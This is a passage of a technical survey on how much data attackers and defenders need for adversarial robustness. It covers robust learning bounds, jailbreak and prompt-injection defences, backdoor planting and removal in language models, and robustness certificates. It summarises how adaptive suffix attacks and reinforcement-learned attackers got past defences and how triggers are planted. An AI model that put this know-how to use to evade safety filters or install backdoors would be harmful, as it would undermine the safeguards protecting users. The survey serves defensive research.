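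Robust learning can be easier than ordinary learning for some classes and perturbation sets. Suppose the class contains every possible classifier and the attacker can turn any input into any other. Ordinary learning is then impossible because the class has infinite VC dimension. But only a constant classifier can be robust to this attacker, so in the realizable case one labeled example is enough to identify it. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, use this example to show that finite VC dimension is sufficient but not necessary for robust learning. They define another dimension that is finite exactly when a class is robustly learnable under a given perturbation set.

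### Large networks and the cost of computation

For large networks, the bound still requires far too many examples to be useful. The bound of 60d/m on the average robust error is below 100% only if m exceeds 60d. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the VC dimension can therefore be at most 833. A class of networks with a VC dimension of one million would need more than 60 million examples for the bound to fall below 100%, and 1.2 billion for it to reach 5%. A better proof might reduce the constant of 60, but the matching lower bound means that no proof covering every source could remove the proportionality to d.

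Computation is a separate obstacle. Both bagging methods assume that the defender can run robust ERM exactly. In the realizable case, this means finding a classifier that no allowed perturbation can break on any training input. Adversarial training only approximates this, because its search for perturbations can miss some. The exact form of binomial-bagging also needs 2^m training runs for m examples, which is more than 10³⁰ runs for 100 examples. The defender can instead train on randomly chosen subsets, and on the order of d* subsets, plus a logarithmic term, are enough for each vote. These runs are independent, so the defender can do them in parallel, which boosting does not allow.

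Montasser proves that the dependence on d* is unavoidable for defenders who can reach the class only through robust ERM. For some classes with d* = 2^(d+1) − 1, any such defender who runs robust ERM fewer than d* times has a robust error above 20% with probability at least 1/3, even with unlimited data. The proof uses two points with opposite correct labels. Each classifier returned so far gives both points the same label, so no combination of those classifiers can tell them apart.

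In ordinary learning, a vote among three classifiers is enough to achieve the best possible rate, but robust learning with d = 20 takes about 2.1 million training runs in the worst case. The exponential factor, which applied to the number of examples in the 2019 bound, now applies to the number of training runs. Classes such as linear classifiers, where d* is about equal to d, need far fewer runs.

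A class does not need improper learning if some member always comes close enough to the majority vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri measure this with the projection number, the smallest k ≥ 2 such that, for any majority vote among members, some member agrees with the vote wherever fewer than 1 in k voters dissent. If k is finite, a proper learner needs on the order of (d · k · log k + log(1/δ))/ε examples. In the class with 300 inputs, a vote among all the members has only one dissenter at each weak spot, but no member agrees with the vote everywhere, so the projection number is at least 4 × 10⁸¹.

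### When the defender does not know the perturbations

All of these learners must be given the perturbation set, at least around the training inputs. The set is easy to specify for pixel changes of limited size, but not for every rewording a person would accept or for attacks nobody has invented yet. Ashtiani and colleagues call the reliance on one known perturbation type a major drawback of the standard theory.

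*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) studies defenders who learn about the perturbations only from attacks. In one version, the defender deploys a classifier and an attacker tries to fool it. After each successful attack, the defender sees the altered input and its correct label and can update the classifier. The defender aims to limit the total number of successful attacks.

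Online learning theory, which studies learners that receive examples one at a time, gives a limit on the number of successful attacks. An online learner's mistake bound is the largest number of mistakes it can make on any sequence of examples that some classifier in the class labels correctly. If one classifier in the class is robust to the unknown perturbations, it labels every altered input correctly, so the attacks form such a sequence. Each successful attack is one mistake, so the number of successful attacks cannot exceed the mistake bound, whatever the perturbations are and however long the attacker keeps trying.

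The best achievable mistake bound is the Littlestone dimension of the class, which is at least the VC dimension and can be much larger. For example, a class of one million thresholds on a line has VC dimension 1. The defender can keep every threshold that fits the labels so far and answer by majority vote. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining thresholds, so the defender makes at most 19 mistakes. With infinitely many thresholds, there is no finite limit on the number of mistakes.

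Extra unaltered data cannot bring this number down to the VC dimension. The 2021 paper proves that, for a suitable source of unaltered inputs and a suitable perturbation set, an attacker can succeed about 10 times against any defender who uses the million thresholds, even one who knows the source perfectly. The defender lacks information about the perturbations that only attacks can provide.

For large models, the bound is again too weak to help. The same halving argument limits the number of mistakes for any finite class to the base-2 logarithm of the class's size. A network with one billion 16-bit parameters belongs to a class of at most 2^(16 billion) members, so the bound can be as high as 16 billion successful attacks. It also holds only if the defender notices each successful attack and learns the correct label, which an attacker has an incentive to prevent.

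A defender may prefer to find the attacks before releasing the model. Suppose the defender has a perfect attack tool, which either returns an altered input that fools the current classifier or guarantees that none exists. The defender can go through the training data repeatedly, passing each successful attack to an online learner, until the tool finds no more. In the realizable case, this takes on the order of (L + log(1/δ))/ε examples, where L is the Littlestone dimension, and the number of tool uses is at most about L times the number of examples. Montasser and colleagues prove that a class is learnable in this way exactly when L is finite. A more complicated learner needs a number of examples that depends only on d and d*, but it uses the tool exponentially many times. Bagging reduces the number of uses to a polynomial in d and d*, multiplied by L.

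Real attack tools can miss perturbations that work. The 2021 paper also covers this case, with a number of examples and tool uses roughly proportional to L, but the guarantee is narrower. It limits how often the same, unchanged tool will succeed on new inputs. It does not cover an attacker who searches better or uses a kind of perturbation that the tool never tries.

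## Whether the defender needs more data than the attacker

In the experiments on image networks, most attackers trained on far fewer examples than the defenders. The argument that the defender is bound to be worse placed has four premises:

1. The attacker chooses from a small class of attacks against one fixed model, whereas the defender chooses from a large class of models and has to withstand every attack.
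2. The attacker needs only one success.
3. The attacker moves second, and can inspect the finished model or query it.
4. The defender doesn't know which attacks will come.

Class size affects how much data is needed. If the attacker needs only one success, the defender must reach a much lower error, which also takes more data. An attacker who moves second has information about the model but still needs computation to exploit it. A defender who doesn't know the attacks lacks information. Distinguishing these shortages matters because additional ordinary examples fix only a shortage of data.

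### A small class against a large one

The finite-class bound on the attacker's tasks also applies to a defender who scores each model by its robust error on the training data, with the number of models replacing the number of attacks. The table shows how many examples are needed for a gap of 0.1 with 95% confidence.

| Who chooses | From what | Logarithm of the class size | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
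| Attacker | 20-token suffixes | 207 | 10,500 |
| Attacker | Patterns on a 224 by 224 image | 458,000 | 23 million |
| Defender | Adjustments to a model that fit in 80 bits | 55 | 2,900 |
| Defender | Networks with a billion 16-bit parameters | 11 billion | 550 billion |

The VC dimensions differ similarly. The suffixes have a VC dimension of at most 299, so a class of networks with a VC dimension of one million would have one at least 3,300 times as large.

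The defender therefore needs more data than the attacker when the defender trains a whole network and the attacker writes a short text. This does not hold when the defender makes only a small adjustment to an existing model, like the 80-bit adjustment that Lamb and colleagues made to a safety checker. The class of models that such an adjustment can produce may not contain a robust one, just as a class of short suffixes may not contain a strong attack.

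The number of attacks doesn't appear in the defender's formula. Under this bound, a defender who faces 10⁹⁰ suffixes needs no more examples than one who faces two, because the score already accounts for the worst attack. Hanneke and Shaeiri proved much the same for infinite classes, up to a constant factor, when the defender knows the allowed perturbations. The computation needed to find the worst attack for each training input does grow with the number of attacks. Particular sources can also require extra data for robustness, as in the Gaussian case, which needed 15 examples instead of one.

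### When one success is enough

Suppose an attacker can try 1,000 independent tasks and needs to break only one. If the robust error is 1%, the attacker will almost certainly succeed. The defender needs a robust error of about 0.005% to keep the attacker's chance of success below 5%.

This requires a lot of data. Suppose the defender with 80-bit adjustments has one that withstands every attack on every training input. By the zero-failure formula, about 560 examples are enough to guarantee a robust error below 10%, but guaranteeing one below 0.005% takes 1.1 million. The premise can therefore multiply the amount of data the defender needs by about 2,000, even if neither class changes.

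But an attacker with this goal doesn't need a universal attack, since they can attack each task separately. Someone who does want a universal attack needs it to work on many tasks, and needs fresh tasks to check that it does.

How much one successful attack matters also depends on the harm it does. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, point out that a defender who reacts to attacks as they appear may be too late if a single answer can cause serious harm. If the misuse requires a long series of answers, the defender has time to notice the first successes and block the rest.

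### Moving second

Defences often look strong until somebody designs an attack for them. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by Nasr and colleagues in which adapted attacks got past 12 recent defences more than 90% of the time. But the original evaluations of those defences had reported almost no failures.

The training method can matter more than the amount of training data. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) compared two defences on five reasoning models, using the same data for both defences on each model. The data were about 100 harmful requests, each paired with a disguised version, and 100 ordinary instructions. One defence trained the model to answer the disguised request as it had answered the plain one. The other trained it to have the same internal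 activations for both requests just before it began to answer.

Shah and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against each model. The attackers succeeded almost every time against the undefended models and almost never against three of the five models with activation training. Training on answers also helped, but less reliably.

Shah and colleagues ran a similar comparison for prompt injections, with 500 injected examples and 500 ordinary ones. On GPT-OSS-20B, training on answers did better against a fixed set of attacks, which succeeded 4.4% of the time compared with 29.6% for activation training. But activation training did better against the trained attacker, which succeeded 37.0% of the time compared with 57.4% for training on answers. Neither defence worked on Gemma-4-E4B. So a hundred pairs were enough to stop one kind of adaptive attacker on some models,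 but 500 injections were not enough on others. A different attacker might also do better than the one they trained.

### How many queries the attacker needs

An attacker without the parameters has to learn about the model by querying it. In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) asked how many queries this takes. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the source of tasks, the correct labels and the defender's training algorithm. It lacks only the defender's training examples and any random choices made during training. After q yes-or-no queries, the attacker must commit to a rule for altering new inputs. In 99% of training runs, the rule has to cause at least half as many errors as an attacker with full knowledge could.

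The main bound comes from counting. With q yes-or-no answers, the attacker can end up with at most 2^q different rules. Suppose that no single rule works on more than a share s of the models that training might have produced. The attacker's chance of success is then at most 2^q · s, so they need

q ≥ log₂(0.99 / s).

If each rule works on one possible model in a million, the attacker needs at least 20 queries. This minimum grows only logarithmically as s shrinks, so it is a weak defence unless s is extremely small.

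With some training algorithms, an attacker learns extremely little from each query. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example. Głuch and Urbanke studied this classifier on data drawn from two parallel line segments, one for each class, and proved that the number of queries an attacker needs grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples. The decision boundary at any point depends only on the examples nearby, so an attacker learns nothing about distant places from a query. In this case more data protects the defender, since doubling the training set roughly doubles the lower bound on queries.

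A classifier that separates the segments with a straight line offers no such protection. However many examples the defender used, the attacker can find two points on the line by binary search, and these determine the whole line. Yet a straight line midway between the segments is the best defence of the three, because with enough training data no allowed perturbation can cross it, and the number of queries an attacker needs matters only if an attack can succeed.

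For a network whose boundary is an ellipsoid in d dimensions, Głuch and Urbanke expect about d² queries to be enough for an attack. In a simplified version of the problem, they prove that the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to d. High accuracy also helps the defender under certain conditions. For example, if the model errs at any given point near the data in at most one training run in a million, but an attacker with full knowledge could break half of all inputs, then an attacker who relies on queries needs at least 18 of them.

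The defender can also add randomness on purpose. One general method at most doubles the ordinary error and forces the attacker to make at least about

(distance between the classes) / (√d · size of the perturbation)

queries, ignoring a constant. For images with 3,072 values and perturbations a thousandth of the distance between classes, that is about 18. Participants in the 2026 prompt-injection competition made some 272,000 attempts, so bounds of this size would hardly have slowed them. But these are lower bounds, and the true numbers may be much higher.

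*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a practical example of a randomised defence, SmoothLLM, which runs a language model on several randomly altered copies of each prompt. Longer attack searches tended to succeed more often, but more copies and heavier alterations lowered the success rate again.

These results concern information about a particular model rather than about the task. Głuch and Urbanke's attacker knows the whole data source, which is like having unlimited data, but still lacks information about the model.

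### Computation on each side

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, the largest comparison of attack and defence by computation, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) trained text classifiers with between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters to resist ten-token suffixes. Each round of training added 200 newly attacked examples to a pool, and the model then trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds reduced attack success from above 90% to below 20%. By then the defender had used about 1,000 attacked examples, while the attacker, who computed a new suffix for each input, had used no training tasks.

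Howe and colleagues then worked out how much computation an attacker needs to keep a 2% success rate as the defender trains for longer. For a given model, the relationship is roughly

attack computation = c · (defence computation)^s,

and s was below 1 for every model size they plotted. If s were 0.5, for example, a defender who quadrupled their computation would force the attacker only to double theirs. When both sides double their computation, attack success rises.

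Larger models did better in a different way. They had a higher c, so attacking them took more computation for the same defence computation. Howe and colleagues suggest that, if this trend continues, attacking a large enough model could eventually take more computation than defending it. They are extrapolating from simple classification tasks. Their attacker also has to run a new search for every input, whereas a universal attack would reuse one search across many tasks, which would favour the attacker more.

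As models grew, the defender needed more computation but fewer training examples. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed the same experiments under a plan registered in advance. On a spam-detection task, the computation needed to bring attack success below 10% grew as the 0.60 power of the number of parameters, while the number of training examples fell as the 0.42 power. A model ten times as large therefore needed about four times the computation and 38% as many examples. Pretraining computation grew in direct proportion to model size, so the defence's computation fell from about 0.3% of the pretraining amount for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

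The training recipe changed with model size, which probably made the small models look harder to defend than they were. Among the four smallest models, which shared a recipe, the estimated power was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.37 to 0.87. The defense also only had to resist an attack of fixed strength, so Canale's result doesn't conflict with the finding that attackers gain when both sides use more resources.

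Model size protects much less against attacks that need little computation. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. An attacker using the model's gradients to search for a suffix needed 20 times as much computation to reach 50% success on the larger model. An attacker using ready-made templates needed only 2.8 times as much, and ten attempts still succeeded on 94% of requests. The attacker can also avoid searching on the target model by optimizing suffixes on another model, although such suffixes worked only 15% of the time on Qwen3-8B.

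Defenders can also use more computation after training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra computation when the model answers adds more robustness if the model has already had robust training.

### Attacks the defender has not seen

A defender who trains against the wrong attack can't make up for it with more examples. In the data that Canale reanalysed, no model trained only against suffixes of random tokens brought the gradient-based search's success rate below 10%, at any size or after any number of rounds. The best still failed 15% to 35% of the time. Howe and colleagues likewise found that training against text at the end of the prompt gave no reliable protection against text at the beginning. Protection carried over to a weaker suffix search, and larger models kept most of it when the attacker placed the text nine-tenths of the way through the prompt.

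Canale also tested how much it helps a defender to know the attack. The experiment used backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model during training. A fixed trigger works like a built-in universal attack. Canale planted a backdoor in each of five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. A defender who knew the trigger removed the backdoor with 128 to 256 examples, whereas general safety training without that knowledge left it in place in four of the five models.

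For one type of backdoor, the defender provably needs no more data than the attacker. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who plant a trigger only through the labels of training examples. The trigger may be a complicated condition instead of a single word. If the model learns to recognize the condition from m labelled examples, a defender with m labelled examples from the same distribution can run the attacker's training procedure and recover the condition just as accurately. If the condition is too hard to learn, as a cryptographic one might be, the attacker can't install it this way.

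Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters closely matched this result when the defender had correct labels. Those labels are hard to obtain because the defender must already have examples of the trigger at work. When Kaneko took the labels from an existing search tool instead, the defender needed more examples, especially for complicated triggers. The proof also does not cover attackers who edit the model's parameters directly.

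### Learning from one example of an attack

A defender who can update the model doesn't need to know the attack class in advance, as long as they learn quickly from the attacks that occur. Peng and colleagues tested this with six jailbreak strategies. For each strategy, the defender saw one or a few successful attempts. A language model then generated 1,000 similar attempts covering various harmful requests, and the defender used them to train a filter that checks prompts before the chat model answers.

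The researchers tested the filter on unseen requests that used either the same strategies or new variants of them, such as a different encoding. With one example per strategy, the filter reduced attack success by 99.6% on the same strategies and by 93.6% on the variants, averaged over three chat models. It refused only slightly more ordinary requests than before.

Much of the protection came from the generated attempts. Without them, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average across both tests, compared with about 1.3% with the full set. All 1,000 attempts for a strategy come from one example, so under the independence argument they would count as one. The additional information came from the model that wrote them, which had already learned from other text how people rephrase requests. That knowledge plays a similar role to the language-model prior in the attacker's bounds. Using the strongest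 generator instead of the weakest lowered attack success by about a further 40%.

Peng and colleagues assume that the defender can recognize a successful jailbreak after it has happened. Their variants stand in for attackers who adapt, but nobody in the experiment designed an attack specifically to get past this filter. They acknowledge that an attacker who did so might find weaknesses in it.

Companies have begun to use similar methods. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a working filter at the security company Sangfor, whose staff collect at least 30 examples of each new jailbreak technique. Language models turn these examples and a written description of the technique into training data. The minimum of 30 is the company's rule, so it doesn't show how few examples would be enough.

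The examples also have to cover the technique's variations. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found that, for two families of jailbreak, the most successful settings failed on some prompts that other settings could break. A defender who blocks only the best-known version may remain vulnerable on those prompts.

A defence sometimes works against attacks it wasn't designed to stop. *Snare* (2026) presents a defence against optimized suffixes that also reduced the success rate of handwritten attacks from 38% to 4%, and of attacks written by a language model from 17% to 6%.

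### Training on short suffixes

If attacks differ only in length, the defender may be able to train on short ones and resist long ones. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) studies this in a simplified one-layer transformer. The model sees a list of solved examples and predicts the answer to a new one, and the attacker adds altered examples to the end of the list. M_train is the number of altered examples added during training, and M_test is the number added in a later attack. In experiments on language models, the same symbols stand for the length of the attacker's suffix in tokens.

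Under their assumptions, the error under attack is at most the sum of two terms that don't depend on these lengths and a third of order

N² · (√M_test / M_train)⁴,

where N is the number of unaltered examples in the list. If the attacker makes the suffix four times as long, the defender only has to double the length used in training to keep this term the same. By this measure, training on 20 tokens and facing 120 is no worse than training on five and facing seven or eight.

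The bound does not include the number of training tasks, because the analysis assumes that the defender trains on the whole source. It concerns how strong the training attacks must be, which affects how much computation the defender needs, not how much data. Under the union bound, by contrast, an attacker who lengthens the attack from 20 tokens to 120 needs about six times as many tasks (62,000 instead of 10,500).

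Fu and colleagues then trained five chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters against suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked them with suffixes of up to 120 tokens. Training against 20-token suffixes reduced attack success by at least 30% in every experiment and took 12 to 14 hours per model, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token suffixes. When they used the same search method for training and attack, attack success had a correlation above 0.7 with √M_test / M_train on every model. This is stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for the square root itself, because other formulas that rise with M_test and fall with M_train would probably correlate well too.

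The pattern was weaker for other search methods. On Llama 3 8B, for example, the correlation was 0.26 for one method and zero for another, although training still kept their success rates at or below 50%. For two other methods, success rates varied too little for a meaningful correlation, because training had reduced them almost to zero in most cases.

Training on longer suffixes did not help against jailbreaks in which a language model rewrites the whole request. On Vicuna-7B, their success rate fell from 84% to 42% after training on 20-token suffixes, but only to 55% after training on 50-token suffixes. A defender can therefore prepare for attacks with longer suffixes than those used in training, but preparing for a different kind of attack is harder.

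*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that adversarial training can bring a simplified transformer close to the best possible robust error on tasks it wasn't trained on. It also proves that standard training can't do this under the theorem's conditions.

### Watermark, defence or transferable attack

The experiments leave open whether some tasks favour the attacker whatever the defender does. Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, prove that every learnable classification task allows at least one of three things:

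- **A watermark.** The owner of a model can plant hidden errors in it and later use them to recognize copies. Someone with much less computation can neither remove the errors nor tell the test inputs from ordinary ones.
- **An adversarial defence.** The defender can train an accurate model and, when an attacker sends inputs, either answer most of them correctly or detect the attack.
- **A transferable attack.** The attacker can produce inputs that look ordinary but cause unusually many errors in every model that a defender with similar resources could train.

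The proof treats watermarking as a game between a player who plants errors and a player who tries to remove them. A player who is good at removing errors can also serve as a defence, by comparing their answers with the model's and raising an alarm if they differ too often. If no such player exists, the player who plants errors can produce either a watermark or a transferable attack.

The theorem measures resources in computation. If the attacker can use T steps, about T² steps are enough for the defender whenever a defence exists under the theorem's assumptions. For an attacker with 10¹⁸ operations, the defender's allowance would be about 10³⁶, a million times the amount that Bartoldson and colleagues estimated would take 3,000 years.

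If the task has a finite VC dimension, a defence exists even against an attacker with unlimited computation. The resources it needs grow polynomially with the VC dimension divided by the error. Unlike the robust classifiers of earlier sections, this defence may reject suspicious inputs instead of classifying them correctly. An attack that uses a string of random tokens could therefore fail because it looks unusual.

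Głuch and colleagues also construct a task in which the attacker needs less data than the defender. The inputs are points on a circle, and a straight line through the centre separates the two classes. Half of the inputs are encrypted in a way that allows computation on them. The attacker uses about 1/ε examples to estimate the line and then sends encrypted points close to it. The defender can't tell that these points lie near the boundary, where even a good classifier makes most of its mistakes.

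At ε = 1%, ignoring constants, the attacker needs about 100 examples and a similar number of steps, and can defeat defenders with up to about 10,000. In the proof's rough calculation, a defender who errs on 0.1% of ordinary inputs errs on 5% of the attacker's. This task falls outside the three-way theorem because an encrypted input has many valid encrypted answers. Głuch and colleagues also prove that any transferable attack requires a basic ingredient of cryptography: two sources of inputs that differ substantially but that no efficient test can tell apart.

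### Who needs more data in each case

The table measures the attacker's data in tasks and the defender's in training examples, and leaves out queries and computation. The entries for an updated defence compare the tasks needed to develop one new attack with the examples needed to block it. These entries are the least certain because the attacker's and defender's figures come from different experiments with different kinds of attack. They also apply only if the defender notices the attack.

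| Attack class | Defence | White-box attacker | Black-box attacker with queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Fixed | Usually the defender: about 20 tasks against 100 or more examples for text, and 500 to 10,000 against 50,000 or more for images | Usually the defender, because the attacker needs more queries but not more tasks |
| Known | Updated | The defender, if the attacker keeps a copy of the model that updates can't reach | Probably about even, since the defender can generate examples in advance and each update may force a new search |
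| Unknown | Fixed | The defender, for whom no number of examples of other attacks may be enough | The defender, for the same reason |
| Unknown | Updated | The defender, if the attacker keeps a copy | About even, or the attacker: roughly 20 tasks to train a text attack against 1 to 30 examples to block a strategy |

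## What a finite test can guarantee

Now consider a tester who has a finished model and n tasks, drawn independently from one source. The tester might want to establish any of four claims, listed here from weakest to strongest:

1. One given attack rarely works on this model.
2. No universal attack in a stated class works on more than a stated share of tasks.
3. The robust error is below a stated rate, even if the attacker can pick a different attack from the class for every input.
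4. The model also withstands attacks outside the class.

The first three claims require nearly the same number of tasks, but the work per task grows enormously from the first to the third, and no number of tasks can establish the fourth claim.

### One given attack

Suppose an attack fails on all 300 tasks in a test. If its true success rate were 1%, this would happen with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. After n failures in a row, the upper limit on the rate is about 3/n, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 tasks.

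If the attack sometimes works, the tester has to estimate a rate. *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Xu and Singh, 2022) uses the two-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality, n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2g²), which gives 738 samples to estimate the rate to within 5 percentage points (g = 0.05) at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05). The paper's samples are random distortions of a perturbation, such as rotations, but the formula also applies to tasks.

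This method is impractical for very rare failures, because bounding the failure rate at one in a million takes about three million tasks without a successful attack. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* studies efficient ways to estimate probabilities too small for plain sampling to detect.

The guarantee covers only the attack that the tester ran. If an attacker changes one word of it, the tester has to start again.

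### Every universal attack in a class

By the union bound, an attacker needed about 10,500 tasks for the measured success rate of every 20-token suffix to be at most 10 points too high. The tester can get a valid upper limit with 150. *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) uses the following argument for image perturbations.

As for the attacker, the single-attack inequality applies to the best attack in the class, because that attack does not depend on which tasks the tester drew. On 150 tasks, its measured success rate falls 10 points or more below its true rate with probability at most 5%. The tester doesn't know which attack this is. But if the tester has scored every attack in the class, the highest measured rate is at least as high as this attack's. So, with 95% confidence,

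universal risk ≤ highest measured success rate + 0.1.

This holds for a class of any size, even an infinite one.

The size of the class matters again if the limit has to be close to the true success rate. Suppose that each of the 10⁹⁰ suffixes breaks 1% of tasks, independently of the others. On 150 tasks, the best-scoring suffix would, by chance, break about 66, so the tester would measure 44% and report a limit of 54%. On 10,500 tasks, the best-scoring suffix would break only about 3.5%. A tester who uses too few tasks is therefore likely to reject a good model but unlikely to approve a bad one.

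The harder requirement is to score every attack. A tester who could score a trillion suffixes a second would need 10⁷⁸ seconds for a single task, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. The same test is easy for a list of 1,000 attacks, because it takes 150,000 runs of the model.

### Every attack on every input

Suppose the tester has a procedure that decides, for each input, whether any attack in the class can break it. The robust error is then the probability that an independently drawn input is breakable. With 150 inputs, the measured share of breakable inputs is at most 10 percentage points below the robust error, with 95% confidence. If none of 300 inputs is breakable, the robust error is below 1%, with the same confidence. As in the defender's bound, these limits don't depend on the number of attacks. Universal risk never exceeds robust error, so both limits also apply to every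 universal attack in the class.

These numbers are far smaller than the 550 billion examples that the finite-class bound required for training a network with a billion parameters. That bound had to cover every network the defender might have chosen after seeing the data. Here the network is fixed before the tester draws the inputs, so the guarantee has to cover only that one network, however large it is.

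### Attacks outside the class

A model that resists every 20-token suffix can be given an added rule that makes it comply with any request followed by one particular 21-token string. The altered model still behaves exactly like the original on every task with every 20-token suffix, so no test limited to those suffixes can distinguish the two, even with unlimited tasks.

The tester can draw conclusions about suffixes longer than those tested only by assuming something about the model, for example that its resistance declines gradually as suffixes get longer. Experiments by Fu and colleagues with suffixes of up to 120 tokens make this assumption plausible for some search methods, but an attacker who plants a backdoor can deliberately violate it.

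| Claim | Tasks for a margin of 10 points | Tasks for a limit of 1% if no attack succeeds | What else the tester needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One given attack rarely works | 150 | 300 | Nothing |
| No universal attack in the class works often | 150 for a valid limit, 10,500 for an accurate one with 20-token suffixes | 300 | A score for every attack in the class |
| Robust error is low | 150 | 300 | An exact decision for each input |
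| Attacks outside the class also fail | No number is enough | No number is enough | An assumption about the model |

Most testers can collect 300 tasks, so for a finished model the main obstacle is usually searching for attacks or proving that none exists. Sample size becomes the main difficulty only when the tolerable failure rate is very low or the tasks are closely related to one another.

### Why a failed search proves less

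In practice, testers search for an attack on each input instead of deciding exactly whether one exists. Suppose the search finds a working attack on a share s of the inputs that have one. If it finds nothing on 300 inputs, the tester knows with 95% confidence that s times the robust error is below 1%. The robust error is then below 2% if s is 50%, but it could be almost 50% if s is 2%. The tester cannot learn s by testing more inputs.

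The 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke with adapted attacks show how small s can be. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives two older examples, defensive distillation and a fast form of adversarial training, which stronger attacks later defeated. According to *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021), testing against specific attacks reveals little about robustness to more powerful ones.

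Testing randomly chosen attacks gives an even weaker guarantee, because an attacker needs only one that works. If 300 randomly chosen suffixes all fail on a request, the tester can conclude that at most 1% of suffixes work on it, which still allows for 10⁸⁸ working suffixes.

To certify robustness, the tester counts an input as breakable unless they can prove that it withstands every allowed perturbation. Certificates therefore give an upper limit on the robust error of the test inputs, while attacks give a lower limit.

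The upper and lower limits can be far apart. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) found very loose upper limits for networks with ordinary or adversarial training. For networks trained to be easy to certify, an exact solver finished within the hour it was allowed, and the two limits met.

Zeng and colleagues give a striking example with universal perturbations of up to 16 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. Three attacks lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by at most 0.4 points, from 99.0% to 98.6%, but the certificate guaranteed only 0.3% of images. The true worst case could be anywhere in between. For a network with certified training, the attacks left 98.6% and the certificate guaranteed 95.7%, so the uncertainty was only about 3 points. (Zeng and colleagues list the images as CIFAR-10, although these accuracies are more typical of MNIST.)

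### How a certificate works

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes the range of values that each neuron in the network could take. If each pixel may change by up to 8, the tester starts with a range from 8 below each pixel's value to 8 above it, and uses these to compute the ranges for the first layer. Those ranges give the ranges for the next layer, and so on to the output. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no allowed perturbation can change the answer.

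The ranges can be too wide because this method doesn't track how neurons depend on each other. If two neurons always have the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but the ranges alone give a difference anywhere from −1 to 1. Such errors can prevent a proof but can't produce a false one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the underlying rule that a certificate may include neuron values no real input could produce, but must never leave out one that a real input could.

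Exact methods avoid this slack by splitting the problem into cases, such as whether a given neuron is on or off, but the number of cases can grow exponentially. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, reports that the best of these methods could handle networks trained for certification, with up to about 100,000 neurons, within minutes. It also notes that rounding errors make some supposedly exact verifiers unsound, and that an attacker can exploit this.

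Randomized smoothing works for a classifier of any design. The defender adds random noise to an input many times, classifies each noisy copy, and answers with the most common class. Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, give the standard guarantee for Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. If the top class has probability at least p and every other class at most q, no perturbation shorter than

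(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

can change the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, this length is 0.64. For a CIFAR-10 image with pixel values between 0 and 1, that is enough to cover any change of up to about 3 out of 255 in every value at once.

The tester has to estimate p and q from a finite number of noisy copies, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. The guarantee also applies only to the vote, which needs many runs of the network for every answer.

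### Certificates against universal perturbations

A per-input certificate also covers universal attacks, but it can greatly understate a network's accuracy under them. In *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, Banerjee and Singh (2024) illustrate this with two images that can each be attacked successfully, but not with the same perturbation. For instance, the network might misclassify one image only when it is brighter and the other only when it is darker. A per-input method can't certify either image, but no single perturbation breaks both, so accuracy on the pair under a universal attack is at least 50%.

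To use this, the certifier has to consider all the images together. An exact calculation needs a yes-or-no variable for almost every neuron on every image, which Banerjee and Singh call practically infeasible even for small networks. Zeng and colleagues first compute, for each image and each wrong class, a linear function of the perturbation that never exceeds the correct class's lead over that class. A solver then finds a shared perturbation that provably leaves the fewest images with a guaranteed lead. The number of yes-or-no variables in this step depends on the number of images and classes, but not on the size of the network.

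The table compares the share of images certified this way with the share certified one at a time. Each figure is an average over three runs with 100 images.

| Network | Largest change per pixel (out of 255) | Certified one at a time | Certified together |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, four layers, ordinary training | 6 | 69.0% | 78.7% |
| The same | 8 | 40.7% | 52.0% |
| MNIST, four layers, adversarial training | 32 | 54.3% | 67.0% |
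| CIFAR-10, smaller ResNet, adversarial training | 3 | 28.7% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, larger ResNet, adversarial training | 3 | 0% | 0% |

The gain reaches almost 13 points, but it disappears for the larger ResNet. If the linear functions are too loose to guarantee anything, combining them doesn't help.

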